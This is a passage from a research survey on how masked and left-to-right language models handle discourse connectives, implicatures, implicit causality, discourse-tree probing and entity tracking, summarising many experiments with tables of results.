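A model that guessed at random between the two answers would get both members of a pair right 25% of the time, while one that always answered "however" would get no pair right. A score below 25% therefore shows that the model tends to prefer one answer even when the destination changes. RoBERTa-large, for example, was right on 43% of the concessions, 67% of the causes and 10% of the pairs, so it gave the same kind of answer to both versions in 90% of the pairs.

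Pair accuracy is also a strict measure, because a strong preference for one connective can hide a real effect of context. Suppose a model gives "however" a probability of 0.30 and "therefore" 0.10 when Mr Brown goes to the shoe store, and 0.25 and 0.15 when he goes to the optician. Both probabilities have moved in the right direction, but "however" is more probable both times, so the pair counts as a failure. The results show that context did not decide the models' choices, but it may still have influenced the probabilities.

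### "And" in the sense of "and then"

The remaining test of competence concerned an implicature. "Maggie did the paperwork by hand and the company bought new computers" suggests that the events happened in that order. Pandia and colleagues followed such sentences with either "which is to say" or "in fact", then repeated both events with a blank between them. The speaker should spell out the implicature after "which is to say", so "before" should be more probable than "after" in the blank, but should cancel it after "in fact", so "after" should be more probable. The test had 160 such pairs.

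| Model | Parameters (millions) | Ordinary text | Cause and concession, both right | "And then", both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| BERT-large | 340 | 51% | 3% | 4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 61% | 0% | 18% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 66% | 10% | 4% |
| ALBERT-base | 11 | 42% | 0% | 2% |
| ALBERT-large | 17 | 48% | 3% | 20% |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 58 | 56% | 7% | 4% |
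| ALBERT-xxlarge | 223 | 57% | 30% | 6% |

No model reached 25% on the implicature. BERT-base had no overall preference between "before" and "after", and was correct 52% of the time with "in fact" and 55% with "which is to say". But it got only 8% of its pairs right, so in about nine pairs out of ten it must have chosen the same word both times, sometimes "before" and sometimes "after". The events in the sentence seem to have determined its choice, and the phrase that should have reversed that choice almost never did.

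In a follow-up, Pandia and colleagues replaced "and" with "and then" in the opening sentence. They reasoned that "before" would now be redundant and "after" contradictory, so each should become less probable. Both words nearly always became more probable instead. RoBERTa-large behaved as expected in 21% of the redundancy items, and no other score exceeded 7%. Chance performance would be 50%. They concluded that the models are sensitive to neither redundancy nor contradiction. A simpler explanation is that "then" makes every word about time more likely later in the sentence. The expected answer for the redundancy items is also doubtful, because "which is to say" introduces a paraphrase, and "X before Y" is a fair paraphrase of "X and then Y".

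Pandia and colleagues also checked whether the models reflect people's preference for hearing about events in the order they happened. The models favoured "after" over "before" at the start of a sentence, which fits that preference, but were divided in the middle of a sentence, where "before" would fit it. Pandia and colleagues do not count this as an error.

### What follows from the failures

After pre-training alone, the eight masked models did not use these contexts to choose between connectives. Attributing this failure to masking would require a left-to-right model that succeeds on the same test, and the experiment included no left-to-right models. Pandia and colleagues excluded them because they cannot use the words after a blank to fill it. Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting each candidate and comparing the probabilities of the complete sentences. *Life after BERT* (Lialin,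 Zhao and colleagues, 2022) did this for GPT-2 on other tests with a blank in the middle.

The results also don't rule out that larger models would do better, because the largest model tested had 355 million parameters. ALBERT-xxlarge did much better than the smaller ALBERT models on cause and concession, but this means little with only 30 pairs. It got nine right, and a model that guessed would get at least nine right about one time in three.

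A further weakness of the implicature items is that Pandia and colleagues did not test them on human readers. They took the right answers from linguistic theory and from experiments on related sentences. The items are long and repetitive, and "in fact" can introduce a stronger statement as well as a correction, so some people might choose "before" after both phrases. The answers to the cause and concession items are better supported, because those items come from a study of how people read.

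### Later tests of concession

Yan Cong, one of Pandia's co-authors, studied concession again with a different method. In *Investigating the Effect of Discourse Connectives on Transformer Surprisal*, Cong, Chersoni and colleagues (2023) left the connective visible and measured how it changed the probability of a later word. In their example, Liz takes a test, then goes home and celebrates. Celebrating is natural if she aced the test and odd if she failed it, but adding "Even so" before the last sentence reverses this.

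They used three left-to-right models, DistilGPT-2, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which have 82 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters respectively. For each model they calculated the surprisal (negative log-probability) of "celebrated". The table gives the surprisal in the incoherent story minus the surprisal in the coherent one, averaged over all the stories, so a positive number means that the word was more predictable in the coherent version.

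| Before the last sentence | DistilGPT-2 | GPT-2 | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connective | 0.70 | 1.04 | 2.14 |
| "Even so" | −0.21 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| "However" | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

With "Even so", only GPT-Neo's difference was statistically significant. It was a quarter of the difference without a connective, but the difference in people's ratings shrank similarly. On a five-point scale of coherence, their ratings differed by 3.1 points without a connective and by only 0.9 with "Even so". Cong and colleagues see a human-like pattern in the largest model. With "However", all three models favoured the coherent story, including one smaller than either BERT model.

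This result is better than the one Pandia and colleagues obtained, perhaps partly because of the measure. Cong and colleagues compared the same word in two contexts, so a model's general tendency to give that word a high probability could not hide the effect of context. The items may also be easier. In the story about Liz, a model could succeed by learning that "however" often separates bad news from good, even if it had learned nothing about how people react to exam results. The change from masked to left-to-right models may also have helped, but nobody has given both kinds the same items, so its effect is unknown.

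The effect has not carried over well to other languages. *On the influence of discourse connectives on the predictions of humans* (2024) describes tests of Italian and Mandarin Chinese GPT-2 models on similar stories in those languages. The Chinese model responded to plausibility and to connectives but had trouble reversing its predictions, and the Italian model responded to neither. The researchers suspect that these results were largely due to the models' vocabularies, which lacked many of the words to be predicted.

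*WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) set a harder problem for 17 left-to-right models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It used invented words so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge of the things described. From "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", a reader can infer that wugs are leafy vegetables. The same follows from "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", since otherwise the dislike would not conflict with the preference. The models had to answer a yes-or-no question about the wugs.

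Of the 17 models, 13 scored at least five percentage points above chance on causal connectives, but all 17 were at chance on concessive ones. Some fell below chance when "although" opened the sentence, as they would if they treated the word like "because". Larger models did no better overall, and instruction tuning made no clear difference. A model with further training in step-by-step reasoning did best on the other relations, reaching 82% on phrases such as "for example", but it still had trouble with concession. A connective's frequency in web text did not predict the scores either, which counts against the view that models fail on concession simply because they see too little of it.

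When Brubaker and colleagues replaced the invented words with real ones, as in a preference for mangos over kale, scores rose and larger models did better. A model can answer such questions from its knowledge of mangos. This suggests that when any test of connectives uses familiar content, improvement with size may come from knowing more about the world. The researchers concede that some contexts in the invented-word test would allow a different reading of the concessive sentences. Models with 14 billion parameters are also small compared with today's leading models. Still, models forty times the size of RoBERTa-large that were trained without masking also fail the invented-word test, so masking cannot be the cause of their failure.

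### Negation, event roles and everyday inference

Pandia and colleagues built on earlier tests by their co-author Allyson Ettinger. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) took sentences from experiments in which people's immediate brain responses did not reflect something that they noticed when they had time to think. A model that relies on quick associations should do badly on the same sentences. The word to predict always came last, so the tests also suit left-to-right models, but Ettinger tested only the two sizes of BERT.

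The best-known result concerns negation. Both sizes of BERT gave the true completion a higher probability than the false one in all of the affirmative sentences and none of the negative ones. For example, "bird" was more probable than "tree" after both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a".

These negative sentences are unnatural, however, because people usually deny things that someone might have believed, and few people would believe that a robin is a tree. Ettinger also used a small set of more natural sentences, such as one about most smokers finding that quitting isn't very easy. The smaller BERT preferred the true completion in 87.5% of the negative sentences in this set, and the larger one did so in all of them. On a matching set of less natural negative sentences, both models again scored zero. BERT may have learned which words usually follow "isn't very" in some contexts without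 learning how "not" affects the meaning of sentences in general.

To test sensitivity to event roles, Ettinger used pairs such as "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had served" and the same sentence with "customer" and "waitress" swapped. BERT-large gave the final verb a higher probability in the right order 86% of the time. The difference was often tiny, and the figure fell to 43% when Ettinger required a gap of more than 0.01. In the restaurant example, "served" was BERT-large's first choice in both orders, but its probability was 0.6 lower in the wrong one. This example would count as a failure on a test of pair accuracy, even though word order had a large effect.

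The last of the three tests requires some inference across sentences. In one item, Pablo wants to cut lumber for shelves, and the model must fill in what he asks to borrow from his neighbour. The expected word is "saw", but BERT-large proposed "car", "house", "room", "truck" and "apartment", which are all things one might borrow or rent. Over 34 such contexts, the expected word was among its top five guesses 53% of the time. Shuffling the words of the first sentence lowered this to 39%, so BERT had used more than the presence of certain words. However, many of the items it still got right after shuffling contained a strongly associated word, such as "touchdown" before "football".

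Lialin and colleagues repeated Ettinger's tests on 17 models, including masked models, left-to-right models, and models such as T5 that were trained to restore damaged text. Only BERT and a compressed copy of it scored zero on the simple negative sentences. Neither the training objective nor the direction of reading predicted how well a model did, and the strongest model overall was RoBERTa-large, which is masked. BERT's total failure on negation therefore does not extend to masked models in general.

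The original tests were too small to rank models reliably, with only 18 sentence pairs in the simple negation set and 44 in the role set. In *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023) enlarged each set to at least 750 pairs, mostly with sentences they generated with GPT-3 and then filtered. They report that BERT is more sensitive to negation than the earlier work implied. But they counted a model as sensitive whenever adding "not" changed its first guess. BERT-large's first guess was "bird" after "A robin is a" and "robin" after "A robin is not a", which counts as sensitivity even though "A robin is not a robin" is just as false as "A robin is not a bird".

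On the enlarged role test, the largest ALBERT had the expected verb among its top five guesses 29% of the time, compared with 26% for RoBERTa-large, 25% for GPT-3 and 19% for the largest GPT-2. There is no sign here that masked models are worse. The scores are also weak evidence about whether any of the models understand event roles, because when Shivagunde and colleagues asked people to complete a sample of the sentences, people's answers matched the expected verb only 10% of the time and hardly agreed with each other.

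### Who is mentioned next

The studies so far mostly concern the meaning of a connective or of a sentence the reader has already seen. Readers also form expectations about what comes next. After "John aggravated Mary", people tend to expect an explanation, and they expect it to be about John. After "John praised Mary", they tend to expect to hear what Mary did. Linguists call the verb's influence on these expectations implicit causality.

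Upadhye, Bergen and Kehler (2020), in *Predicting Reference*, tested these expectations in two left-to-right models, GPT-2 large and Transformer-XL. They left out BERT because their text stops before the word to be predicted, whereas BERT normally uses the text on both sides of a word. Each sentence mentioned a man and a woman, so the probabilities of "he" and "she" showed which of them the model predicted would be mentioned next.

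When the sentence ended in a full stop, the type of verb made no difference to Transformer-XL, which gave the subject 51% in both cases. GPT-2 gave the subject 59% after verbs like "aggravated" and 66% after verbs like "praised", which is the wrong way round. With "because" added, GPT-2's figures became 63% and 42%, and Transformer-XL's became 61% and 45%. Both models had learned something about who gets the blame or credit with these verbs, but this showed only when a connective signalled that a reason would follow. Without a connective, a reader also has to anticipate the discourse relation, and there was no sign that the models did.

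Other contrasts gave weak results in the right direction. The figures for people come from earlier experiments with similar sentences:

| Sentence | People: subject mentioned next | GPT-2 large | Transformer-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man jogged to the woman." | 84% | 63% | 57% |
| "The man handed a gift to the woman." | 51–57% | 54% | 52% |
| "The man was handing a gift to the woman." | 80% | 62% | 57% |

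People expect to hear what the woman did with the gift once she has it, but while the man is still handing it over, they keep their attention on him. The models' expectations barely changed between the two cases. Upadhye and colleagues conclude that the models' predictions mostly do not resemble those of human readers. Masking cannot explain these failures, because the models work from left to right and were tested on the task they were trained for, predicting the next word.

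### Implicit causality after "because"

Davis and van Schijndel (2020), in *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models*, kept the word "because" and tested 246 verbs on left-to-right models. They trained 25 LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, and compared them with Transformer-XL, trained on the same text, and GPT-2 XL, trained on about ten times as much. In the LSTMs, the verb had no real effect on the choice between "he" and "she". Transformer-XL responded only to verbs that point to the subject. GPT-2 XL followed the human pattern both for those verbs and for verbs that point to the object.

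The same verbs also affect how people read a sentence such as "Anna scolded the chef of the aristocrats who was/were...". "Scolded" makes readers expect a reason, and the clause beginning with "who" may supply it, so they are more likely to attach that clause to the chef. "Studied with" doesn't create this expectation. None of the models, including GPT-2 XL, showed this effect in their predictions, although the internal states of both Transformers did distinguish the two kinds of verb. Davis and van Schijndel suggest that a different training objective may solve the problem. Their evidence counts against left-to-right prediction, which has been proposed as an alternative to masking.

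Kementchedjhieva, Anderson and Søgaard (2021), in *John praised Mary because he?*, made the most direct comparison. Their masked models were BERT and RoBERTa-large, and their left-to-right models were GPT and GPT-2 medium. They added two sizes of ELECTRA, which reads in both directions but learns to spot words that another network has replaced. For each of 305 verbs, they made 200 versions of a sentence with different names and counted how often the pronoun for the subject was more probable ($s$) and how often the pronoun for the object was ($o$). The verb's bias is

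$$100 \times \frac{s - o}{s + o}$$

which runs from −100, always the object, to 100, always the subject. If the subject wins in 150 versions and the object in 50, the bias is 50. They then correlated these scores with scores from human sentence completions, where 1 would mean an identical ranking of the verbs.

| Model | Training | Correlation with people | After correction for fixed preferences |
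|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Masked | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa-large | Masked | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| GPT | Left-to-right | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| GPT-2 medium | Left-to-right | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| ELECTRA | Detecting replaced words | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| ELECTRA-large | Detecting replaced words | 0.72 | 0.71 |

BERT and GPT are about the same size and were trained on similar amounts of text, yet BERT, the masked model, was much closer to people. The correction matters most for GPT-2, which nearly always favoured the object. This is another case where a default preference hides some sensitivity to context.

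The two kinds of model received different sentences. The left-to-right models continued "John praised Mary because", while the masked models filled the blank in "John praised Mary because ___ was a dax", where "dax" is a made-up noun. The extra words carry no information about the cause, but they might still have made the task easier. When the researchers looked for the verb's bias in the internal states instead, which compares the models on equal terms, the difference nearly disappeared, with a correlation of 0.67 for BERT and 0.64 for GPT. GPT had apparently learned much of what BERT had but made less use of it.

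Kementchedjhieva and colleagues then tested sentences in which the stated reason contradicts the expectation set up by the verb. "Criticised" leads readers to expect a reason to do with the person criticised, but in "John criticised Mary because he was fed up" the reason lies with John. People take longer over such sentences but still get them right. Masked models such as BERT and RoBERTa, along with ELECTRA, made more mistakes on them than on sentences where verb and reason agreed. The differences were smaller and less consistent for left-to-right models such as GPT, but this does not show that those models use context better, because they had responded little to the verb in the first place. The models that had best learned the association between verb and person were also the ones it misled, which fits the suspicion that they rely on the verb more than on the meaning of the whole sentence.

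The pattern also depends on the language. *Uncovering Constraint-Based Behavior in Neural Models via Targeted Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports the expected effect of the verb in all the English and Chinese models it covers, including RoBERTa, but little or no effect in Spanish and Italian. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues found a moderate correlation for a German BERT and almost none for a Spanish one. They suggest that models have less to learn from in Spanish because speakers often leave out subject pronouns. But Chinese speakers also leave them out, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

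A perfect score would not show what the model had understood. Some linguists regard implicit causality as part of a verb's meaning, which a learner could pick up without reasoning about anyone's intentions. *Implicit causality in GPT-2* (Huynh, Lentz and van Miltenburg, 2022) tested whether GPT-2 gave a sensible reason along with the right pronoun. GPT-2 mostly chose pronouns in line with the verb's bias. The researchers then had it complete 1,000 sentences, removed repetition, replaced offensive output, and asked three people to rate how reasonable each explanation was. Only 32% of the explanations averaged 4 or more out of 5. One of the poor ones was "The woman surprised the man because he was wearing a black suit", which would make sense if the man had surprised the woman. With more common verbs, GPT-2's pronoun choices were closer to people's, but its explanations were rated slightly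 lower.

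## What discourse structure can be found inside the models

A cloze test measures only what a model predicts. The masked models that failed to choose the right connective might still represent how two clauses are related, without using that information to fill the blank. In the implicit causality experiments, for example, GPT's internal states reflected a verb's bias much better than its pronoun choices did. Part of the case for masked models therefore depends on what researchers find when they examine those models' internal states directly.

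### Seven models and seven discourse tasks

*Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models* (Koto, Lau and Baldwin, 2021) compares seven models with different training objectives, using separate probes for each model's 12 layers. Six of the models have 110 to 121 million parameters, and ALBERT has 12 million.

| Model | Training objective | Training text (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Masking, and judging whether two stretches of text were consecutive | 16 |
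| RoBERTa | Masking | 160 |
| ALBERT | Masking, and judging the order of two stretches | 16 |
| ELECTRA | Masking, and detecting replaced words | 16 |
| GPT-2 | Left-to-right prediction | 40 |
| BART | Restoring damaged text | 160 |
| T5 | Restoring damaged text | 750 |

In four of the tasks, the classifier had to choose the next sentence from four candidates, put three to seven shuffled sentences back in order, supply a connective, or pick the better of two endings for a story. The other three tasks come from rhetorical structure theory, which describes a text as a tree of clause-like units. These tasks are dividing a text into units, deciding which of two linked units is the main one, and naming the relation between them.

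RoBERTa and BART's encoder (the half of the network that reads the text) did best overall. BERT did surprisingly well for the oldest masked model in the group, mostly in layers seven to ten, while GPT-2 did worse. Choosing the next sentence was easy, and all the models except T5 reached at least 80% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

Sentence ordering was much harder. Koto and colleagues scored it by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and averages 0 for random ones, and the best models reached only about 0.4. For example, if the right order of five sentences is A B C D E, the answer B C D A E scores 0.4. Performance fell as the number of sentences rose. Ordering may be harder than recognising the next sentence because a model can often do the latter by topic, but the sentences in a shuffled passage all share a topic, so ordering them depends more on how they are related.

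RoBERTa's result shows that a model trained only by masking can lead such a comparison, but masking may not be the reason, because RoBERTa had ten times as much text as BERT. More text is not enough by itself, since T5 had the most and did poorly. GPT-2 also did worse than BERT despite having more text. It reads from left to right, so its state for each word contains nothing about later words. This may have put it at a disadvantage, because Koto and colleagues averaged the states of all the words in a sentence. The ranking also depends on the tests, since RoBERTa scored below BERT on DiscoEval.

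Koto and colleagues repeated the tasks in Chinese, German and Spanish, using only BERT models. Scores differed between languages, but the layers that worked best for each task were largely the same.

### How much the classifier learns by itself

To find out how much of a probe's success comes from its own training, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave classifiers a second task with meaningless labels. The real task was to identify parts of speech from the states of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random. "Dog" might always have label 7, whatever the sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a classifier that gets them right must have memorised them. The difference between the two accuracies is called selectivity:

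| Classifier | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three classifiers label parts of speech equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learns meaningless labels nearly as well. Its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. A linear classifier, which only multiplies the numbers in a state by fixed weights and adds them up, is less able to learn the task without relying on what ELMo encodes.

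Control tasks can also change which representation looks better. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes words easier to identify, and so makes their labels easier to memorise. Koto and colleagues trained a classifier with hidden units on as many as 17,000 labelled examples, so the size of their scores and small differences between models call for the same caution.

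*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike language because they always give a word the same label, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although other tests indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded with the help of the model's states. Control tasks are still a standard check, and a survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), recommends comparing a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on them.

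Random word labels are a less suitable comparison for discourse, because a discourse relation holds between two stretches of text that may never occur together again. Studies of discourse more often compare the trained network with an untrained copy and with simple rules that ignore the words.

### Perturbed masking

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, avoided training a classifier. They used BERT's response to hidden text to measure how much one part of a document depends on another. Take an invented text with three units: "The match was off", "because the pitch had flooded" and "so we went home". The method works as follows:

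1. Hide every token of "so we went home", run BERT, and average its states at the hidden positions.
2. Hide "The match was off" as well, run BERT again, and average the states at the same positions as before.
3. Measure the distance between the two averages. A large distance means that "The match was off" had a strong influence on what BERT represented in place of "so we went home".
4. Do the same for every pair of units, in both directions.
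5. Build the tree whose links have the largest total influence, with every unit except the root attached to one other unit.

If $D$ is the document and $h_i$ is the average state at the positions of unit $e_i$, the influence of $e_j$ on $e_i$ is

$$f(e_i, e_j) = \lVert h_i(D \setminus \{e_i\}) - h_i(D \setminus \{e_i, e_j\}) \rVert$$

where the symbol $\setminus$ means that the units after it are hidden.

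Wu and colleagues compared the trees with human annotations of scientific abstracts. The attachment score was the percentage of units attached to the correct unit. BERT scored 34.2 or 34.4, depending on the algorithm that built the tree, and an untrained BERT scored 6.3, so training by masking and next-sentence prediction added about 28 points.

However, a rule that attaches every unit to the one before it scores 41.5 on the same abstracts. BERT correctly identified more than 60% of the links between neighbouring units, but at most 7.3% of the links between units with one other unit between them, about the same as the untrained network. A learned preference for nearby text could therefore account for most of the 28 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that BERT's success with neighbouring units may come from next-sentence prediction, in which case masking explains only part of it.

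The same method worked better for grammar. On short sentences, BERT's trees scored 58.6, while the better of two simple chains scored 49.5. BERT beat a simple baseline within sentences but not between them, as one would expect if masking taught more grammar than discourse.

Wu and colleagues reply that their method gives only a lower bound. It does not steer BERT towards the trees that linguists draw, and BERT may organise a document in another useful way. The method also hides whole clauses, which almost never happened in BERT's training, so the input is unfamiliar.

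### Discourse trees from attention

Huber and Carenini (2022), in *Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models*, looked for discourse trees in the attention of BERT and of BART's encoder. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head separately sets how strongly every position draws on every other. BERT has 144 heads in all. Huber and Carenini used the strength of attention between two discourse units as a measure of how closely they were related, and built a tree from each head. For documents longer than the model accepts, they moved a window through the text one token at a time and averaged the results.

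They built two kinds of tree. One groups neighbouring units into larger and larger spans, and the other links each unit directly to another. For the best head of each model, the table gives the percentage of spans or links that match human annotations. RST-DT consists of newspaper articles, and GUM has texts from 12 genres.

| | Spans, RST-DT | Spans, GUM | Links, RST-DT | Links, GUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
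| BERT | 35.7 | 33.0 | 45.3 | 45.2 |
| BART | 39.1 | 31.8 | 41.7 | 41.8 |
| Untrained BERT | 25.5 | 23.2 | 13.3 | 12.4 |
| Simple rule | 9.3 | 9.4 | 40.4 | 41.7 |
| Parser trained on the same collection | 72.0 | 58.6 | 71.2 | 56.7 |

Interpreting these scores requires comparing them with both an untrained network and a simple rule. For links, BERT scores more than 30 points higher than its untrained copy but less than five points higher than a rule that joins the units in a chain. BART is hardly better than the chain. For spans, the simple rule does badly, but training adds only about 10 points to the untrained network's score of about 25. That gain is better evidence of learned discourse structure than the link scores, since no simple rule in the comparison accounts for it.

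The trees support this reading. The link trees mostly resembled chains, while the span trees were closest to the output of parsers trained on human annotations. Such parsers missed more than 20% of the spans that the models got right.

Huber and Carenini also examined versions of the models fine-tuned for tasks such as summarising news or judging reviews. The discourse information stayed in largely the same heads, which suggests it came from pre-training. But they identified the best head by comparing all of them with the human trees, so someone without those trees would not know which head to choose.

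### Dialogue

In *Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues*, Li, Huber and colleagues (2023) addressed that problem using chats between players of an online game. They picked the head whose tree had the strongest links on average, a method that requires no human annotations. They scored the trees by F1, which penalizes both wrong and missing links. Attaching every unit to the previous one gives an F1 of 56.8.

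With pre-training alone, BART's trees scored 56.6, slightly below this rule, and the best of its 192 heads reached only 57.6. Li and colleagues raised the score to 57.2 by training BART to put shuffled utterances from such chats back in order, and to 59.3 by also using 50 annotated dialogues to choose the head. Parsers trained on annotated chats reach about 74.

The rule can never find a link between units that are not neighbours. BART found 20% of these links, and 41% of the ones it proposed were right, though it found few across longer distances. BART therefore had some information about the structure of the chats beyond the order of the turns. This does not show in the overall score because BART lost as much on neighbouring units as it gained elsewhere.

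None of the trees from perturbed masking or attention show how the linked passages are related. A tree may correctly join "the match was off" to "the pitch had flooded" without indicating that the flood was the cause. The trees therefore don't show whether the models distinguish cause from concession, the distinction that was difficult in the cloze tests.

### Information held and information used

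Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, so a masked model could encode a discourse relation without using it to choose connectives. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to alter the internal states that seem to carry it and check whether the output changes accordingly. For example, suppose a probe finds that a model represents a box as empty. If the model uses that information, erasing it should make the model more likely to write about taking something out of the box. Studies of entity tracking have combined probes with such interventions.

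Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested BART and T5 on texts that give the initial contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid, followed by instructions to pour, mix or drain them. Both models had learned by restoring damaged text and were then trained further to predict the next instruction. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict a beaker's contents after the instructions from the encoder's states for the words that gave its initial contents. This is possible because the encoder reads in both directions, so the states of early words can include information from later instructions.

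The probe correctly identified the contents of about 75% of beakers in both models. Assuming that nothing had changed gave 62.7%, and probing an untrained network gave 64.9%. T5 reached 74.1% even without the further training, so most of its advantage came from pre-training. In a control experiment, reading a beaker's contents from the words describing a different beaker barely worked.

They then prepared two texts with the same beginning, one that drained the first beaker and one that drained the second. They copied the model's internal states for the second beaker from the second text into the states from the first. The combined states implied that both beakers were empty, which was true in neither text. The models appear to have used the information that the probe found, because T5's next instruction was consistent with two empty beakers 75% of the time, compared with 38% and 29% for the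 unaltered states, and BART's was 58% of the time, compared with 20% and 16%.

### A correction to the beaker result

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, showed that most of the beakers were too easy to be a good test. In 62.7% of cases the beaker still had its initial contents. In another 24.9% it had gone from full to empty, which a model can often predict from a single instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker". Only the remaining 12.4% required the model to combine the initial contents with later changes. The probe was right on 86.8% of the easy cases and 3.1% of the harder ones.

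The intervention has a similar limit, because both of its texts describe a beaker being drained completely. It shows that the models used the fact that a beaker had been drained, but not that they could track several changes.

Kim and Schuster designed a harder test, similar to the BabyLM entity-tracking task. It has seven boxes and up to 12 operations, such as moving an object to another box. The model must name exactly what one box contains instead of choosing from five options. The test has no operation that empties a box whatever it holds, so no single sentence reveals the answer.

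Kim and Schuster gave each model two worked examples and no training on the task. Flan-T5, a version of T5 further trained on instructions, mostly repeated the boxes' initial contents. So did the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on left-to-right prediction, mainly of ordinary text. A GPT-3.5 model was still right more than a quarter of the time after seven changes to a box. A GPT-3.5 model trained without human feedback also had this advantage, so Kim and Schuster attribute it to the large amounts of computer code in the GPT-3.5 models' training data, since writing a working program requires keeping track of each variable. OpenAI disclosed little about these models, so other differences may have contributed. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) reports a benefit from code in several models whose weights are public.

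When Kim and Schuster fine-tuned the small T5, it learned the task almost perfectly. It still got about half of the changed boxes right when the test descriptions shared almost no words with the training examples. A T5 with random parameters learned little more than to answer that the box was empty. Training to restore damaged text had evidently made tracking learnable for T5, even though it did not track the boxes without fine-tuning. Both kinds of training objective produced models that failed in this way.

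### Tracking in short stories

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, argue that the box task resembles a reasoning puzzle more than ordinary reading. They wrote short stories in which someone tidies a room by moving up to four objects between places such as a drawer and a bag. They tested 48 people and several families of left-to-right models. For base models, they compared the probabilities of two continuations, one in which the character later picks up an object from where it is and one in which she picks it up from somewhere else.

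People chose correctly 79% of the time and did worse as the number of objects and moves grew. In Pythia, a family of base models, accuracy rose from 54% with 70 million parameters to 90% with 12 billion. The model with 410 million parameters, not much larger than BERT-large, matched people. Replacing the objects' names with made-up words changed accuracy by at most three percentage points, so the models weren't relying on where keys or letters are usually found. In the OLMo 2 family, instruction tuning helped models answer direct questions but did not improve their choice between continuations.

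This is good evidence that word prediction can teach a simple form of tracking to models of modest size, before any post-training. It is less clear that the models have surpassed human readers, because people had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 to answer, while a model can attend to every word of the story as it answers. The task is also easier than the boxes task in one respect. In the examples Drożdż and Heilbron give, the last sentence in which an object is moved names its new place, so a model can succeed by finding that sentence without combining it with earlier ones. Pythia and OLMo 2 were also trained on code, so the results do not show whether ordinary text would have been enough.

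### Combining the facts only when asked

A model could answer correctly by keeping a running account of the story or by searching back through it at the end. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) investigated which happens in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, using the boxes task and mainly CodeLlama-13B, a left-to-right model trained extensively on code. They trained linear probes on the model's state at the last word before the answer. Probes for whether an object was in the box being asked about were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for the location of every object mentioned in the text were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing.

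Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant facts about a box once the text names it, rather than tracking all seven boxes as it reads. A linear probe could miss information stored in a more complicated form, but probes at other positions did no better, and Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. Both models process the operations before the text names the box in question. A masked model can process the question and the operations together, so the finding may not apply to masked models.

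The experiments also distinguished information the model held from information it used. When an object is taken out of a box in the text, CodeLlama marks it as removed, and a probe could detect this mark in the states of both the object's name and the box's number. Erasing the mark from the object's name made the model list the object again, but erasing it from the box's number did not, although the probe had been more accurate there. The mark the model used recorded that the object was gone, but not which box it had left.

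From this, Tang and colleagues predicted a mistake that the original test could not reveal because it never put the same object in two boxes. They told the models to remove a hat from Box 0 when the only hat was in Box 3, then asked what Box 3 contained. CodeLlama left out the hat in 84% of such cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Erasing the mark restored the missing object in about two thirds of CodeLlama's failures.

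## Whether pragmatic competence comes from pre-training or from later training

Most of the cloze and probing experiments used base models. Assistants have also had post-training, and the best of them handle hints and indirect answers well. If this ability comes mainly from post-training, it is weak evidence about what models can learn by predicting words in ordinary text. Two studies of models with and without post-training reached opposite conclusions about how much base models can do.

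### Yes-or-no implicatures

In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested language models on 600 short exchanges from film scripts and practice papers for an English exam. In one, Esther asks whether Juan can come to her party on Friday, and he answers, "I have to work". The model is given the exchange followed by "which means", and it is right if it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes". Guessing scores 50%, and people averaged 86.2%. The researchers tested each model with and without solved examples at the start, and averaged its accuracy over six wordings of the task.

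One group of models was trained on instructions that annotators wrote once for a whole dataset, and another on data in which every example had its own instruction.

| Training | Models | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, masked | BERT, RoBERTa | 55%, 56% | 53%, 57% |
| Pre-training only, left-to-right | GPT-2, GPT-3, OPT, BLOOM and others | 51–61% | 58–69% |
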